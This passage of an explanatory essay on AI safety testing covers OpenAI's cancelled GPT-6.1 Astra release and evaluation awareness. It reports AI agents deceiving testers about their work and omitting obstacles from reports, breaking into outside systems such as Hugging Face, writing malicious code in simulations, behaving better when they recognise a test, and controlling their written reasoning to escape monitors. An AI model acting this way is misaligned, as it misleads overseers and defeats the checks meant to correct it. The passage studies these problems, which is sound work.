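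GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways. It was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A customer who looked only at finished work might well have preferred the new model, much as users in the 2025 trial had liked the flattering GPT-4o.

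This time OpenAI had tests aimed at the fault itself. Deception was also easier to establish than flattery, because a tester who knows what an agent did can check the agent's account against it, while no such record can show whether a compliment was excessive. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise in 2025 to block releases over bad behaviour, but the company also had other reasons for caution. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems.

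OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to find the cause and reward the correct behaviour in further training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Such omissions make work look better to whoever asked for it, so OpenAI had evidently not removed every tendency to give pleasing reports.

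### Models that recognise a test

The checks on GPT-4o went wrong partly because users shared a bias. The model itself can cause a different kind of shared error. A model that can tell when it is being tested, and behaves better then, may pass every test it recognises, even if the tests are very different and written by different people. Physicists did not have this problem with Perrin's grains, which settled the same way whether or not he was counting them.

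OpenAI uses *metagaming* to mean a model's reasoning about how people are grading or overseeing it, rather than about the task itself. The company notes that such reasoning is harmless by itself, but a model would need it to get around its training or monitoring.

In the earlier formula for channels, this kind of recognition adds to *q*, the chance of an error common to all the channels. If a model with a dangerous habit has a 30 per cent chance of recognising every test and behaving well throughout, more tests of the same kind cannot bring its chance of passing them all below 30 per cent. Only tests that the model could not recognise would bring it lower.

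OpenAI built one test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes outside its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after publishing its safety report on Astra, the company added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in all settings. It listed the model's awareness of evaluations among the things readers should consider.

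Outside researchers were more sceptical. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that had early access to Astra, found that the model recognised tests more often, according to the AI news site Transformer. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thought a fall from a high rate to almost zero suggested that OpenAI had suppressed specific behaviours without removing the motives behind them.

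The UK's AI Security Institute simulated similar incidents and got a different result from OpenAI's. Astra wrote malicious code and deceived simulated developers, sometimes after being explicitly told not to use the internet. The institute warned that Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it might not behave the same way in reality. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then exceeded their permitted limits.

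None of this shows that Astra was pretending to be well behaved, since a model can notice a test and still behave as it would have anyway. But we can't tell from its good results whether it was pretending. The problem is not going away, as OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Realistic work gives a model fewer clues that it is in a test. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors the released model whenever it uses tools. But the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra could control this reasoning better than its predecessor could. Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in it. A record of which files an agent changed or which websites it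 visited does not depend on what the agent writes about itself.
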